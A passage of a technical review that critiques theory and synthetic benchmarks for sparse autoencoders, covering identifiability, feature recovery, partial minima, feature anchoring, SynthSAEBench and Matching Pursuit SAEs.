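This condition does not require any latent to point along $d_i$. Tang and colleagues conclude that when there are more latents than features, infinitely many SAEs satisfy it, including some that recover no features.

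An SAE with ReLU can reconstruct every possible activation perfectly with just two latents per coordinate, one that reads the coordinate and one that reads its negative. For a coordinate of 3 the two latents output 3 and 0, and for −3 they output 0 and 3. The decoder subtracts the second from the first to recover the coordinate. In 768 dimensions this takes 1,536 latents, and it works however many features are on. Rotating the axes gives another SAE that reconstructs perfectly, so there are infinitely many of them.

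These SAEs have hundreds of latents active on almost every input, so an L1 penalty would greatly increase their loss. The theory's loss has no such penalty, so the example is better evidence about plain reconstruction than about ReLU SAEs as researchers usually train them.

The theorem treats every $\sigma$ alike, but the freedom it describes depends a great deal on how many latents may fire, which TopK limits to $k$. If $k = 1$, a feature presented alone is reconstructed as a multiple of a single decoder direction, so the reconstruction can be exact only if that direction is parallel to the feature. Zero loss would therefore force the decoder to contain every feature. If $k = 2$, two latents can share a feature, and neither has to match it.

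Tang and colleagues also prove that the true features give a low loss when overlaps are small enough. Their construction uses the feature directions as both encoder and decoder. But under a plain ReLU, each feature weakly activates every latent whose direction overlaps positively with its own, and these small errors add up. For 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a rough calculation gives a squared error of about 1.1 times the feature's squared length, slightly worse than outputting zero. Directions chosen to overlap less would reduce this error, and a threshold that ignores weak activations would remove most of it. Without such a threshold, an SAE made of the true features can easily have a higher loss than the SAE that copies coordinates.

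### Latents that get stuck

The theory's second explanation for failure is that training can stop at a bad solution. For example, an SAE might have two latents, of which only the stronger may fire, and two equally common perpendicular features to reconstruct, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the first latent fires on both features, with an output of 1 each time, the error is lowest when it decodes to their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each feature then has a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 1, whereas an SAE with one latent per feature would have no error.

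The second latent never fires, so its weights don't affect the loss and gradient descent doesn't change them. Researchers call such a latent dead. The first latent can't improve either, because its outputs of 1 are the best ones for the current decoder, and the average is the best decoder direction for those outputs.

Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum, meaning that changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, as long as the same latents keep firing for the same features. An earlier version of the theory called such points local minima, which is a stronger claim. For example, the function $(1-xy)^2$ has a partial minimum at $x = y = 0$ that is not a local minimum. Its value there is 1, and changing either $x$ or $y$ alone leaves it at 1, but changing both can lower it.

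Their general theorem covers every achievable way of assigning each feature to one latent such that at least one latent is assigned two or more features. They claim that each such assignment has a partial minimum with positive loss, but their proof has a gap. They take any encoder that produces the assignment, fit the best decoder, and argue that changing the encoder then can't lower the loss. Their calculation rules out improvements from lengthening or shortening a latent's encoder direction, but not from rotating it.

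That gap matters when one feature is more common than the other. In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature counts three times as much in the loss. If the shared latent outputs 1 for both, the best decoder direction is $(0.75, 0.25)$ and the loss is 1.5. Changing the outputs to 1.2 for the common feature and 0.4 for the rare one lowers the loss to 1.2. Refitting the decoder then moves it further toward the common feature, and the ratio between the two outputs triples in every round. The updates never converge to a point where the latent still responds to both features, so the partial minimum described in the theorem doesn't exist here.

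Stuck solutions are still possible, as the case with equal frequencies shows, but the theorem doesn't support the claim that every such mixture of features is a trap. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't establish where gradient-based training ends up, so even with a correct list of traps, we wouldn't know how often SAEs fall into them.

### An account of feature absorption

Tang and colleagues trace feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general one's cases, to concepts arranged in a hierarchy, where a parent such as "dog" is present whenever one of its breeds is. (The earlier version of the theory used the term for any latent that responds to two or more features.)

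Suppose a dog latent responds with 1.0 to poodles, 0.9 to terriers and 0.6 to Border Collies, and outputs zero below a threshold of 0.5. Multiplying its encoder weights by 0.8 reduces the responses to 0.8, 0.72 and 0.48, so the latent no longer fires for Border Collies. A new latent that points directly at the Border Collie feature can then fire for them instead. The proof consists of these two steps, followed by an argument from the theorem on partial minima that training can get stuck in the resulting configuration.

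The argument shows that absorption is achievable, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce it. A loss that rewarded sparsity would favor absorption, which uses one active latent instead of two, but the theory's loss doesn't reward sparsity. The first step also needs a threshold above zero, because a plain ReLU latent with no bias fires for the same inputs however much its weights shrink.

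The word "parent" is also a problem. The theory has a feature for each breed but none for "dog", which is only a name for the group of breeds that one latent responds to. If the network also had a dog direction that was active for every breed, features would no longer fire independently or one at a time. Tang and colleagues list the independence assumption as one of their limitations, because real concepts are often correlated.

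### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. They draw 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, one for each feature, and push them apart until no overlap exceeds 0.1. In each sample, each feature is active with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An active feature's strength is a fixed minimum plus a random amount from an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. The sample is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The default dataset has 100,000 samples.

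The SAEs had 16,000 latents, 16 times the number of features. Tang and colleagues report the share of features whose best match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95, and the average best match over all features.

| Method | Features recovered | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 0.982 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 |
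| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 |

Crosscoders recovered 56.4% of the features and transcoders 23.6%. ReLU and JumpReLU scored very poorly. By a rough calculation, 16,000 random directions would have an average best match of about 0.15, so training hardly improved on chance for these two.

The TopK SAE did better than its 84.9% recovery rate suggests. Its average match over all features was 0.983, so the features that missed the threshold must have had an average match of at least 0.88. At the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues used, it would have recovered at least 93% of the features.

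The score also compares the true features with the encoder's directions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues and most others use the decoder's. This matters because a latent's encoder has to detect its own feature without responding to others. For example, if two features in a plane are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a latent that detects the first without picking up the second needs the encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$, whose cosine similarity with the first feature is only 0.8. An SAE built this way measures both features' strengths exactly, and its decoder directions match both features exactly, yet a cosine threshold of 0.9 on the encoder would count neither as recovered.

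The overlap in that example is 0.6, far above the benchmark's limit, so the effect is probably much smaller in the benchmark. Even so, Tang and colleagues describe encoder directions rotating away from the features while the decoder compensates. Scoring the decoder as well would show how much of the ReLU SAE's score of zero comes from this rotation.

### Ten features at a time

The Linear Representation Bench satisfies the theory's assumptions of addition, independence, nonnegative strengths and limited overlap by construction, but not its assumption of sparsity. With 1,000 features and a firing probability of 0.01, a sample has about ten active features on average, whereas the theory's central approximation concerns samples with one.

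The probability that exactly one feature is on is

$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{999} \approx 0.00044,$$

or about one sample in 2,300. A dataset of 100,000 samples would contain around 44 of them. More than 950 of the 1,000 features would never appear alone.

In the newest version of the theory, the gap between the real loss and the approximation is at most $n^2p^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error the SAE makes on any input. The average loss can't exceed $C$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $np$ is below 1. For $n = 1{,}000$ features, that means a firing probability $p$ below 0.001. At the benchmark's default, the bound is $100C$, which is too large to be informative. Even at $p = 0.001$, about 42% of the samples with any active feature have two or more, compared with about 5% at $p = 0.0001$.

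The approximate loss can therefore be close to zero on this benchmark even if the SAE reconstructs typical samples poorly, because the loss gives weight only to samples with a single feature. Tang and colleagues highlight near-zero approximate loss with no feature recovery as a striking finding. This fairly illustrates the equation, but it concerns 0.04% of the data. They concede that their bounds may get much worse at the moderate sparsity common in practice, and this also applies to their own benchmark.

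Some of the theory doesn't depend on features being rare. The ReLU SAE that copies coordinates is perfect at any level of sparsity, so the benchmark can fairly test whether training tends towards such solutions. The benchmark can't show that the one-feature approximation explains the results, and it has no parent and child features, so it can't test the theory's account of absorption.

### Giving the method part of the answer

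Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy. If reconstruction leaves too many solutions open, a researcher can supply some known directions as anchors. Training then penalizes any difference between these anchors and the encoder and decoder weights of the first few latents. Tang and colleagues hope that fixing some latents correctly will help the others match their features too.

On the Linear Representation Bench, Tang and colleagues used 100 of the 1,000 true directions as anchors. Recovery is defined as a share of all the features, with no exception for the ones supplied. If the anchored latents all count as successes, the improvement on the remaining 900 features is smaller than the headline figures:

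| Method | Without anchors | With 100 anchors | Other 900 features, if all anchors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.80% | 89.38% | 88.2% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.70% | 87.32% | 85.9% |
| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% | 53.0% |

TopK's gain shrinks from 2.7 percentage points to about 1.4. The crosscoder's gain becomes a loss of about 3.4 points, which would mean that anchoring made the crosscoder worse at finding features it wasn't given.

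These last figures assume that every anchor passes the threshold, which may not be true. With 100 anchors, the ReLU SAE still recovered 0% of the features, although the anchors alone should have brought it to 10%. Its average best match rose by 0.04, about half of what 100 perfect matches would have added. Either its anchored latents ended up some distance from their anchors, or the scoring excluded them. Reporting recovery separately for the anchors and the other features would resolve this.

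A clearer fault is that the third version of the paper reports a recovery rate that can't be right under its stated scoring rule. In a test that varied the number of features, a ReLU SAE with 100 anchors supposedly recovered 85.5% of 1,000 features, with an average best match of 0.292. The rule counts a feature as recovered if its best match is above 0.9, so 85.5% recovery would require an average of at least 0.77. Another test in the same version gives 0% recovery for what appears to be the same set-up. The first test's neat decline in recovery from 100% to 8.6% as the number of features grows therefore isn't good evidence for the theory.

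Tang and colleagues also tried anchoring on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They used images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Without anchors, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered none of the classes. With 30 anchors, all three recovered about 24%, and the average best match, which had been between 0.51 and 0.68, rose to about 0.85.

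Thirty anchors account for only 3% of the classes, so counting the anchors can't explain this result. But the anchors and the answer key are the same kind of object. Each anchor is the average activation over the images in one class, and the key consists of such averages for all 1,000 classes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a class average is a mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{class}] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i \mid \text{class}]\; d_i$$

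The average for Border Collies would include fur, grass, daylight and anything else common in those photographs. It would equal a single feature direction only if everything else canceled out. An SAE that had learned whole class averages could therefore score better against this key than one that had separated fur from grass.

Similar classes also have similar averages, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. A latent anchored to one breed might exceed the threshold for several others, because the scoring rule lets one latent match many features. If each of the 30 anchors matched eight classes, that would be enough to produce the 24%. An easy check would be to score the anchors alone, without an SAE or training, much like the crude variance-sorting method that Reisach and colleagues used in causal discovery. If the anchors also scored 24%, the result would not be evidence about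 identifiability.

Anchoring could still be useful to someone who already knows some of a model's concepts and wants an SAE to include them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring needs known directions and list the availability and quality of anchors as a limitation.

### Results that could have gone against the theory

A theorem that infinitely many bad solutions exist is compatible with almost any recovery score. Training may have found one of those solutions when ReLU SAEs recover nothing and avoided them when TopK recovers 85%, so neither result could have contradicted the theorem. The theory also treats the two methods alike, so the large difference between their scores doesn't follow from it.

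Varying the sparsity is a better test, because the theory suggests that features should be easier to recover as they become rarer and the data approach the one-feature case. Tang and colleagues ran this experiment at settings labeled 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They describe these numbers as the probability that a feature is off and read the near-perfect recovery at 0.1 as support for the theory.

The labels appear to be reversed. The results at 0.01 are identical to those on the default benchmark, where features are off 99% of the time, so the numbers must be the probability that a feature is on. The setting presented as the sparsest is then the densest, with about 100 features active per sample:

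| Average active features | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 84.8% | 83.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

JumpReLU does worse on denser data, as the theory suggests. The three methods that limit the number of active latents do better, contrary to the theory's prediction.

Another experiment offers a likely reason. On data with about ten active features, a TopK SAE recovered 100% of the features with $k = 32$, 93.9% with $k = 64$ and 86.7% with $k = 128$. Tang and colleagues attribute the perfect score to extreme sparsity that closely matches their assumptions, but $k$ is a setting of the SAE, and the data were equally sparse in all three runs. A simpler explanation is that spare latents reduce recovery. When an SAE can use 128 latents to represent ten active features,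 it can split each feature among several latents. When it has to represent 100 active features with a similar number of latents, it has little room to split them. This would account for both experiments, and it fits the earlier point that zero loss forces recovery when only one latent may fire.

Changing the limit on overlap was a much weaker test. TopK recovered between 84.2% and 85.2% of the features at limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but this is little evidence of robustness because the generator stops adjusting directions once they satisfy the limit. Among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, even the closest pair usually overlaps by less than 0.2, so the generator would normally leave them unchanged at limits of 0.2 and 0.5, and no run tested features that actually overlap by 0.5.

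The one experiment on a language model was about dead latents. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one run, after 5,000 of the 30,000 training steps, they used resampling, an existing technique that restarts dead latents and points them towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. The final loss was noticeably lower than in ordinary training.

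They take the lower loss as evidence that partial minima had been holding training back. The theory could have failed this test, but almost any theory would predict that putting unused latents to use lowers the loss, and engineers were resampling dead latents before this theory existed. The lower loss also doesn't show that the SAE found more of Llama's features, because the theory's central result is that an SAE can reach a perfect loss without finding any.

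## Synthetic data with linear features and more realistic structure

In the Linear Representation Bench, features fire independently and equally often, and none is a special case of another. In language, however, a text about poodles is also about dogs, words for kitchens and cooking turn up together, and a few concepts are far more common than the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include this kind of structure. Its activations are still sums of feature directions, so it can show what causes problems for SAEs even when the linear representation hypothesis is true.

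### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions start out random, and a short optimization pushes them apart. On average, a feature's closest neighbor overlaps with it by about 0.15. The generator then makes each activation in five steps:

1. It draws one random number $g_i$ per feature from a bell curve. The numbers share 25 hidden factors, so some features tend to get high numbers together.
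2. It switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold, $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's target firing rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64. Target rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, roughly as word frequencies do.
3. It gives each active feature a random strength, averaging between 4 and 5.
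4. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below each root. A child can stay on only if its parent is on, and only one child of each parent can be on at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
5. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds the results, and adds a small constant vector.

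The fourth step makes children rarer, so the generator raises their starting rates to compensate. About 34 features are active at a time. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They reason that a language model almost certainly has more features than any SAE has latents, so a realistic test should force an SAE to leave some features out.

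### What 4,096 latents recovered

They trained five SAE designs at average L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally, behind Matryoshka.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes, simple classifiers that learn from labels showing when each feature is on. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to detect nearly all of these features with a single linear readout each. But the probes' F1 is averaged over features, while the SAE's is averaged over latents. Each latent is scored on the feature it matches best, so several latents can get credit for the same feature.

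SAEs have since caught up with the probes. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes leaving Anthropic's model Claude to run experiments on the benchmark. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. One of the main changes was an encoder that estimates the latents, computes the reconstruction error, and uses it to partly correct the estimate. A reader who had tried the same thing reported an F1 of 0.989, using a step that switches off any latent whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. So the original gap between SAEs and probes came from particular SAE designs and training methods, and it is possible to score higher than the probes did.

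Recovery of the directions improved less, with the best MCC rising from 0.78 to 0.84. But the maximum here is probably well below 1. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, which amounts to having a perfect encoder, its MCC was only about 0.87.

The shortage of latents explains why. Suppose every dog in the data belongs to one of four equally common breeds, and all the features have the same strength and perpendicular directions. If an SAE has a latent for "dog" but none for the breeds, it reconstructs best when the dog latent's direction includes a quarter of each breed:

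$$w = d_{\text{dog}} + \tfrac14\,(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4), \qquad \cos(w, d_{\text{dog}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/16}} \approx 0.89$$

The latent fires exactly when it should, but its direction is wrong because it mixes in other features, which researchers call hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard hedging as a failure that better methods should overcome, since SAEs on language models presumably also have too few latents. But a method that only minimizes reconstruction error can't overcome it, however good its encoder is.

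### Matching Pursuit, from a small tree to a language model

An ordinary SAE's encoder computes all its latents at once, which causes errors when feature directions overlap. For example, two features might have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with an encoder that uses these same directions. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the encoder still gives the second a reading of 0.6. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SAEs depend on directions being nearly perpendicular, and so are poorly suited to concepts arranged in a hierarchy. The same team makes a similar argument in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), using images of handwritten digits.

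Their alternative is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which adapts an older signal-processing algorithm and chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, $r_0 = a$. At each step it picks the latent $j_t$ whose direction has the largest projection onto the residual, and subtracts that projection:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, \langle w_j, r_t\rangle, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - \langle w_{j_t}, r_t\rangle\, w_{j_t}$$

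In the two-feature example, the first step removes the first feature completely, so the second latent has nothing left to respond to and stays off. The algorithm can still get strengths wrong when both features are on. If their true strengths are 1 and 0.5, the first two steps give estimates of 1.3 and 0.32.

The theory behind the method gives three guarantees. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, and it never grows. With unlimited steps, the reconstruction gets as close to the activation as the dictionary allows. These guarantees apply to reconstruction with a given dictionary and don't imply that training will find the right one. Any set of directions that spans the space, such as the coordinate axes, would eventually reconstruct every activation.

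Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were top-level, and three of those had three children each. One or two concepts were on at a time. When all the directions were perpendicular, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, because their latents for the children also contained the parent's direction. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered the dictionary perfectly, even when concepts at the same level had a similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the structure, and at 0.9 every method did badly.

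This benchmark suited Matching Pursuit well. Parent and child concepts had perpendicular directions, as the method assumes, and there were enough dimensions for every concept, so the data contained no superposition. Costa and colleagues also trained the other SAEs to use 1.36 latents on average, the true number of active concepts, but let Matching Pursuit continue until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct. Absorption uses one fewer latent, so the target favored absorption in the other SAEs.

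Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations of real image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, better than other designs with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues warned that their design might suit other kinds of structure poorly, and they didn't present it as a superior SAE.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had seemed to solve absorption, but that result didn't carry over to a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2b. Matching Pursuit again gave the best reconstructions, but its latents were worse at picking out known concepts, and it scored much worse on absorption. Chanin cautions that the analysis wasn't rigorous, and it covered only a few SAEs.

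SynthSAEBench produced the same pattern with known features. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more and recovered the features less well. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits chance overlaps between directions.

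A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Once the algorithm has removed the main features, the residual points in a roughly random direction. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random latents has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the residual, so subtracting that latent removes 1.7% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, where latents overlap more, the figures are about 0.23 and 5%. Higher overlap therefore makes each extra step improve the reconstruction more, whether or not the chosen latent represents a feature that is present.

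The 20-concept test couldn't have revealed this, because it had no superposition. SynthSAEBench matched the Gemma results where the smaller benchmark didn't, which is good evidence for adding realistic structure. It would be better evidence if Chanin hadn't published the Gemma results first.

### Features too rare to find

Korznikov and colleagues used data with no hierarchy or correlation, and instead made it difficult by packing in 32 features per dimension, where most earlier tests had used about two. When all features fired equally often, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly as BatchTopK, and only TopK recovered the features.

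In the more realistic setting, the features' firing rates ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Explained variance barely depends on rare features here. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all firings, while the rarest 35% account for only about 0.15%, so an SAE could miss all of these rare features with no visible effect on its reconstruction.

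Even a perfect method might not find all the features, because the rarest ones hardly ever appear. In a million activations, a feature that fires once in 316,000 inputs appears about three times. Suppose an oracle told a researcher exactly which activations contained it. The researcher could average those activations and subtract the overall average, which would leave the feature's direction plus some noise from the 20 or so other features active each time. After $m$ appearances, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true direction would be roughly

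$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+20/m}}$$

This passes the threshold of 0.8 after about 36 appearances. The share of features that appear that often depends on the size of the dataset:

| Training activations | Features expected to appear at least 36 times |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52% |
| 1 million | 75% |
| 10 million | 99% |

These limits aren't strict, because a better method could subtract the features it had already learned and would then need fewer appearances to learn the rest. Korznikov and colleagues don't state how many activations they used, so TopK's 43% could be most of what was achievable or less than half of it. A shortage of data can't explain the lower scores of the other three designs, because TopK found several times as many features in the same kind of data.

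SynthSAEBench hardly tests this problem. Its rarest features have a target rate of one in 2,000, and SAEs train on 200 million activations, so even those features should appear about 100,000 times.

### Why the rankings disagree

These tests don't agree on which SAE design is best:

| Test and measure | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Representation Bench, features recovered | 84.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 83.7% |
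| 3,200 features, equal rates, features recovered | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost none | almost none |
| 3,200 features, uneven rates, features recovered | 43% | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |
| SynthSAEBench run by Korznikov and colleagues, average best match, k = 20 | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.441 | 0.309 |
| The same, k = 100 | 0.825 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.375 |
| SynthSAEBench run by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, MCC | not tested | middle | middle | best (0.78) |

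The generators and SAEs behind these scores differ a great deal:

| | Linear Representation Bench | Korznikov and colleagues' data | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features / dimensions | 1,000 / 768 | 3,200 / 100 | 16,384 / 768 |
| Average active features | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| Typical interference | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Firing | independent, equal rates | independent, equal or uneven rates | correlated, hierarchical, uneven rates |
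| SAE latents | 16,000 | 3,200 | 4,096 (recommended) |

The interference figures are rough estimates of the typical error that other active features add when an encoder reads one feature along its own direction, expressed as a fraction of a feature's strength. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, about 40 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical present one. In SynthSAEBench there would usually be none, which fits the probes' high scores.

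TopK came first in every test that included it, although its lead on the Linear Representation Bench was negligible. Korznikov and colleagues call its success on their own data an artifact of the simplified set-up because, on Gemma's activations, a trained TopK SAE and versions with partly random weights scored almost the same on the usual proxy metrics. But metrics this insensitive can't show that TopK lost its advantage. TopK also kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, which is much less simplified. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left plain TopK out of their comparison, so Matryoshka came first there without being tested against its strongest competitor.

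Matryoshka came first in one set of runs on SynthSAEBench and last in the other, and the number of latents may be part of the reason. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many latents their SAEs had in these runs. But if their measure averages over all 16,384 features, TopK couldn't have scored 0.825 with 4,096 latents. Each latent would have to represent four features, and a direction shared equally by four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. So their SAEs probably had more than 4,096 latents, or their average covered fewer features.

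The studies also differed in tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed an extra training term that reduced the number of dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit synthetic data, which may be why JumpReLU performed about as well as BatchTopK in their tests despite scoring zero on the Linear Representation Bench.

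SynthSAEBench's structure may also favor Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general latents first and specific ones later, because its generator makes general features the most common. In the layout given in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, and the 5,504 unrelated features are the rarest. An SAE with 4,096 latents is therefore tested mostly on hierarchical features.

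The sizes also match. The top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, and the Matryoshka SAEs' first three nested groups had the same numbers of latents. This could be a coincidence, since such numbers are common in computing. The match in sizes also can't fully explain why Matryoshka did best, because it still did best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees with different level sizes. They don't report a variation without any hierarchy, which would be the most direct test.

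The choice of L0 also matters, since a ranking at one setting may not hold at another. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features on average, so $k = 20$ allowed too few latents, and raising it to 100 improved every design's recovery. The Linear Representation Bench has 10 on average, and raising $k$ from 32 to 128, which allowed far too many latents, made TopK worse.

### Does failure here predict failure on real models?

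Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say that a more realistic setting than theirs would only be harder.

Their Gemma-2-2b data are a counterexample, at least for interference. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if 160 features were active at a time (the L0 of many of the SAEs they trained on it), the interference would be about 0.26, well below the 0.44 in their artificial data. BatchTopK's near-total failure on the artificial data is therefore compatible with much better recovery on Gemma.

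SynthSAEBench, at 0.21, is a more plausible lower bound, and Matching Pursuit did badly both there and on Gemma. But even SynthSAEBench may be harder than a language model in some ways. Its generator chooses directions without regard to which features fire together, whereas a trained network might arrange its features so that those that often fire together interfere less.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also draw the stronger conclusion that the bottleneck is in SAEs' architectures and training, not in the linear hypothesis. People often explain SAEs' failures on language models by saying that the hypothesis may not hold exactly, but SAEs fail even on synthetic data where it does.

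The later improvements support only half of this claim. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 without any change to the data, so architecture and training were limiting SAEs on this benchmark. But the data always satisfy the hypothesis, so they can't show how much worse SAEs would perform if it were false. In language models, SAEs may well handle linear features badly and some features may also not be linear.

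The improved SAEs showed no clear gain on language models in Chanin's early tests. The new encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on SynthSAEBench, and with a gentler correction any effect was hard to tell from noise. This is weak evidence against the claim that architecture is the only bottleneck, because there is another likely explanation. Chanin suspects that Claude had partly tuned the SAE to this one generator, and planned to build a set of generators with different properties to guard against that.

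### Five familiar patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic is that it reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents.
- Supervised probes detect features better than SAE latents do.
- Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision.
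- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

They say this shows that performance on the benchmark transfers to real models. The more likely an unrealistic generator is to produce the same patterns, the weaker this evidence is. The trade-off between precision and recall would appear almost anywhere, because a detector that fires more often usually catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. We would also expect classifiers trained with labels to beat SAEs trained without them.

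The similarity of BatchTopK and JumpReLU is more informative because the Linear Representation Bench didn't reproduce it, though the similarity may depend on tuning. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with different SAEs, Matryoshka's latents were no longer good. The Matching Pursuit result is the strongest of the five because a smaller, less realistic benchmark had given the opposite result.

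Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how much they overlap. They varied several of these settings and found broadly the same ranking each time. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it also can't be used to tell which settings are right. If the ranking is the same at every level of correlation, a match with the ranking on language models supports all of those levels equally.

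They also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to model. One candidate is a large constant offset in the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to such offsets. SynthSAEBench adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28, so it probably provides little evidence about models with large offsets.

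The five patterns would be stronger evidence for the linear account if rival generators, such as one whose features lie along curves instead of straight lines, failed to produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that a realistic linear generator had a 90% chance of reproducing all five patterns and a curved one had an 80% chance. Seeing the patterns would then raise the probability of the linear account from 50% to only 53%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing generators in this way as future work, but they tested only linear ones.

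## Data that break a method's assumptions

SynthSAEBench can't provide that comparison, because each of its features is a single direction and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score recovery by matching directions. Testing the linear account requires mismatched benchmarks, whose generators deliberately break one or more of a method's assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE design can find only concepts arranged in a particular way. They derived this arrangement for each of three designs, generated data that violate it, and built a new SAE to handle those data. In their experiments, a concept is a labeled group of activations, such as all those for verbs.

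### Where a latent can fire

An SAE's encoder computes a reading for each latent, $v_j = e_j \cdot a + b_j$, where $e_j$ is the latent's encoder direction. A nonlinear function then turns the readings into latent values. Hindupur and colleagues describe this function as a projection, which replaces the list of readings with the nearest list in an allowed set. For ReLU, the allowed lists have no negative numbers, so (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0, 0.5). For TopK, the allowed lists also have at most $k$ nonzero entries, so with $k = 1$ the same readings become (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

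The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which each latent fires. A latent that stands for one concept needs a region that contains that concept's activations and no others.

A ReLU latent fires when $e_j \cdot a + b_j > 0$, and a JumpReLU latent fires when the same quantity exceeds a learned threshold. In both cases, the activations that make the latent fire form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates its activations from all others.

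TopK makes latents compete. With $k = 1$ and no biases, latent $j$ fires when its reading is positive and at least as large as every other:
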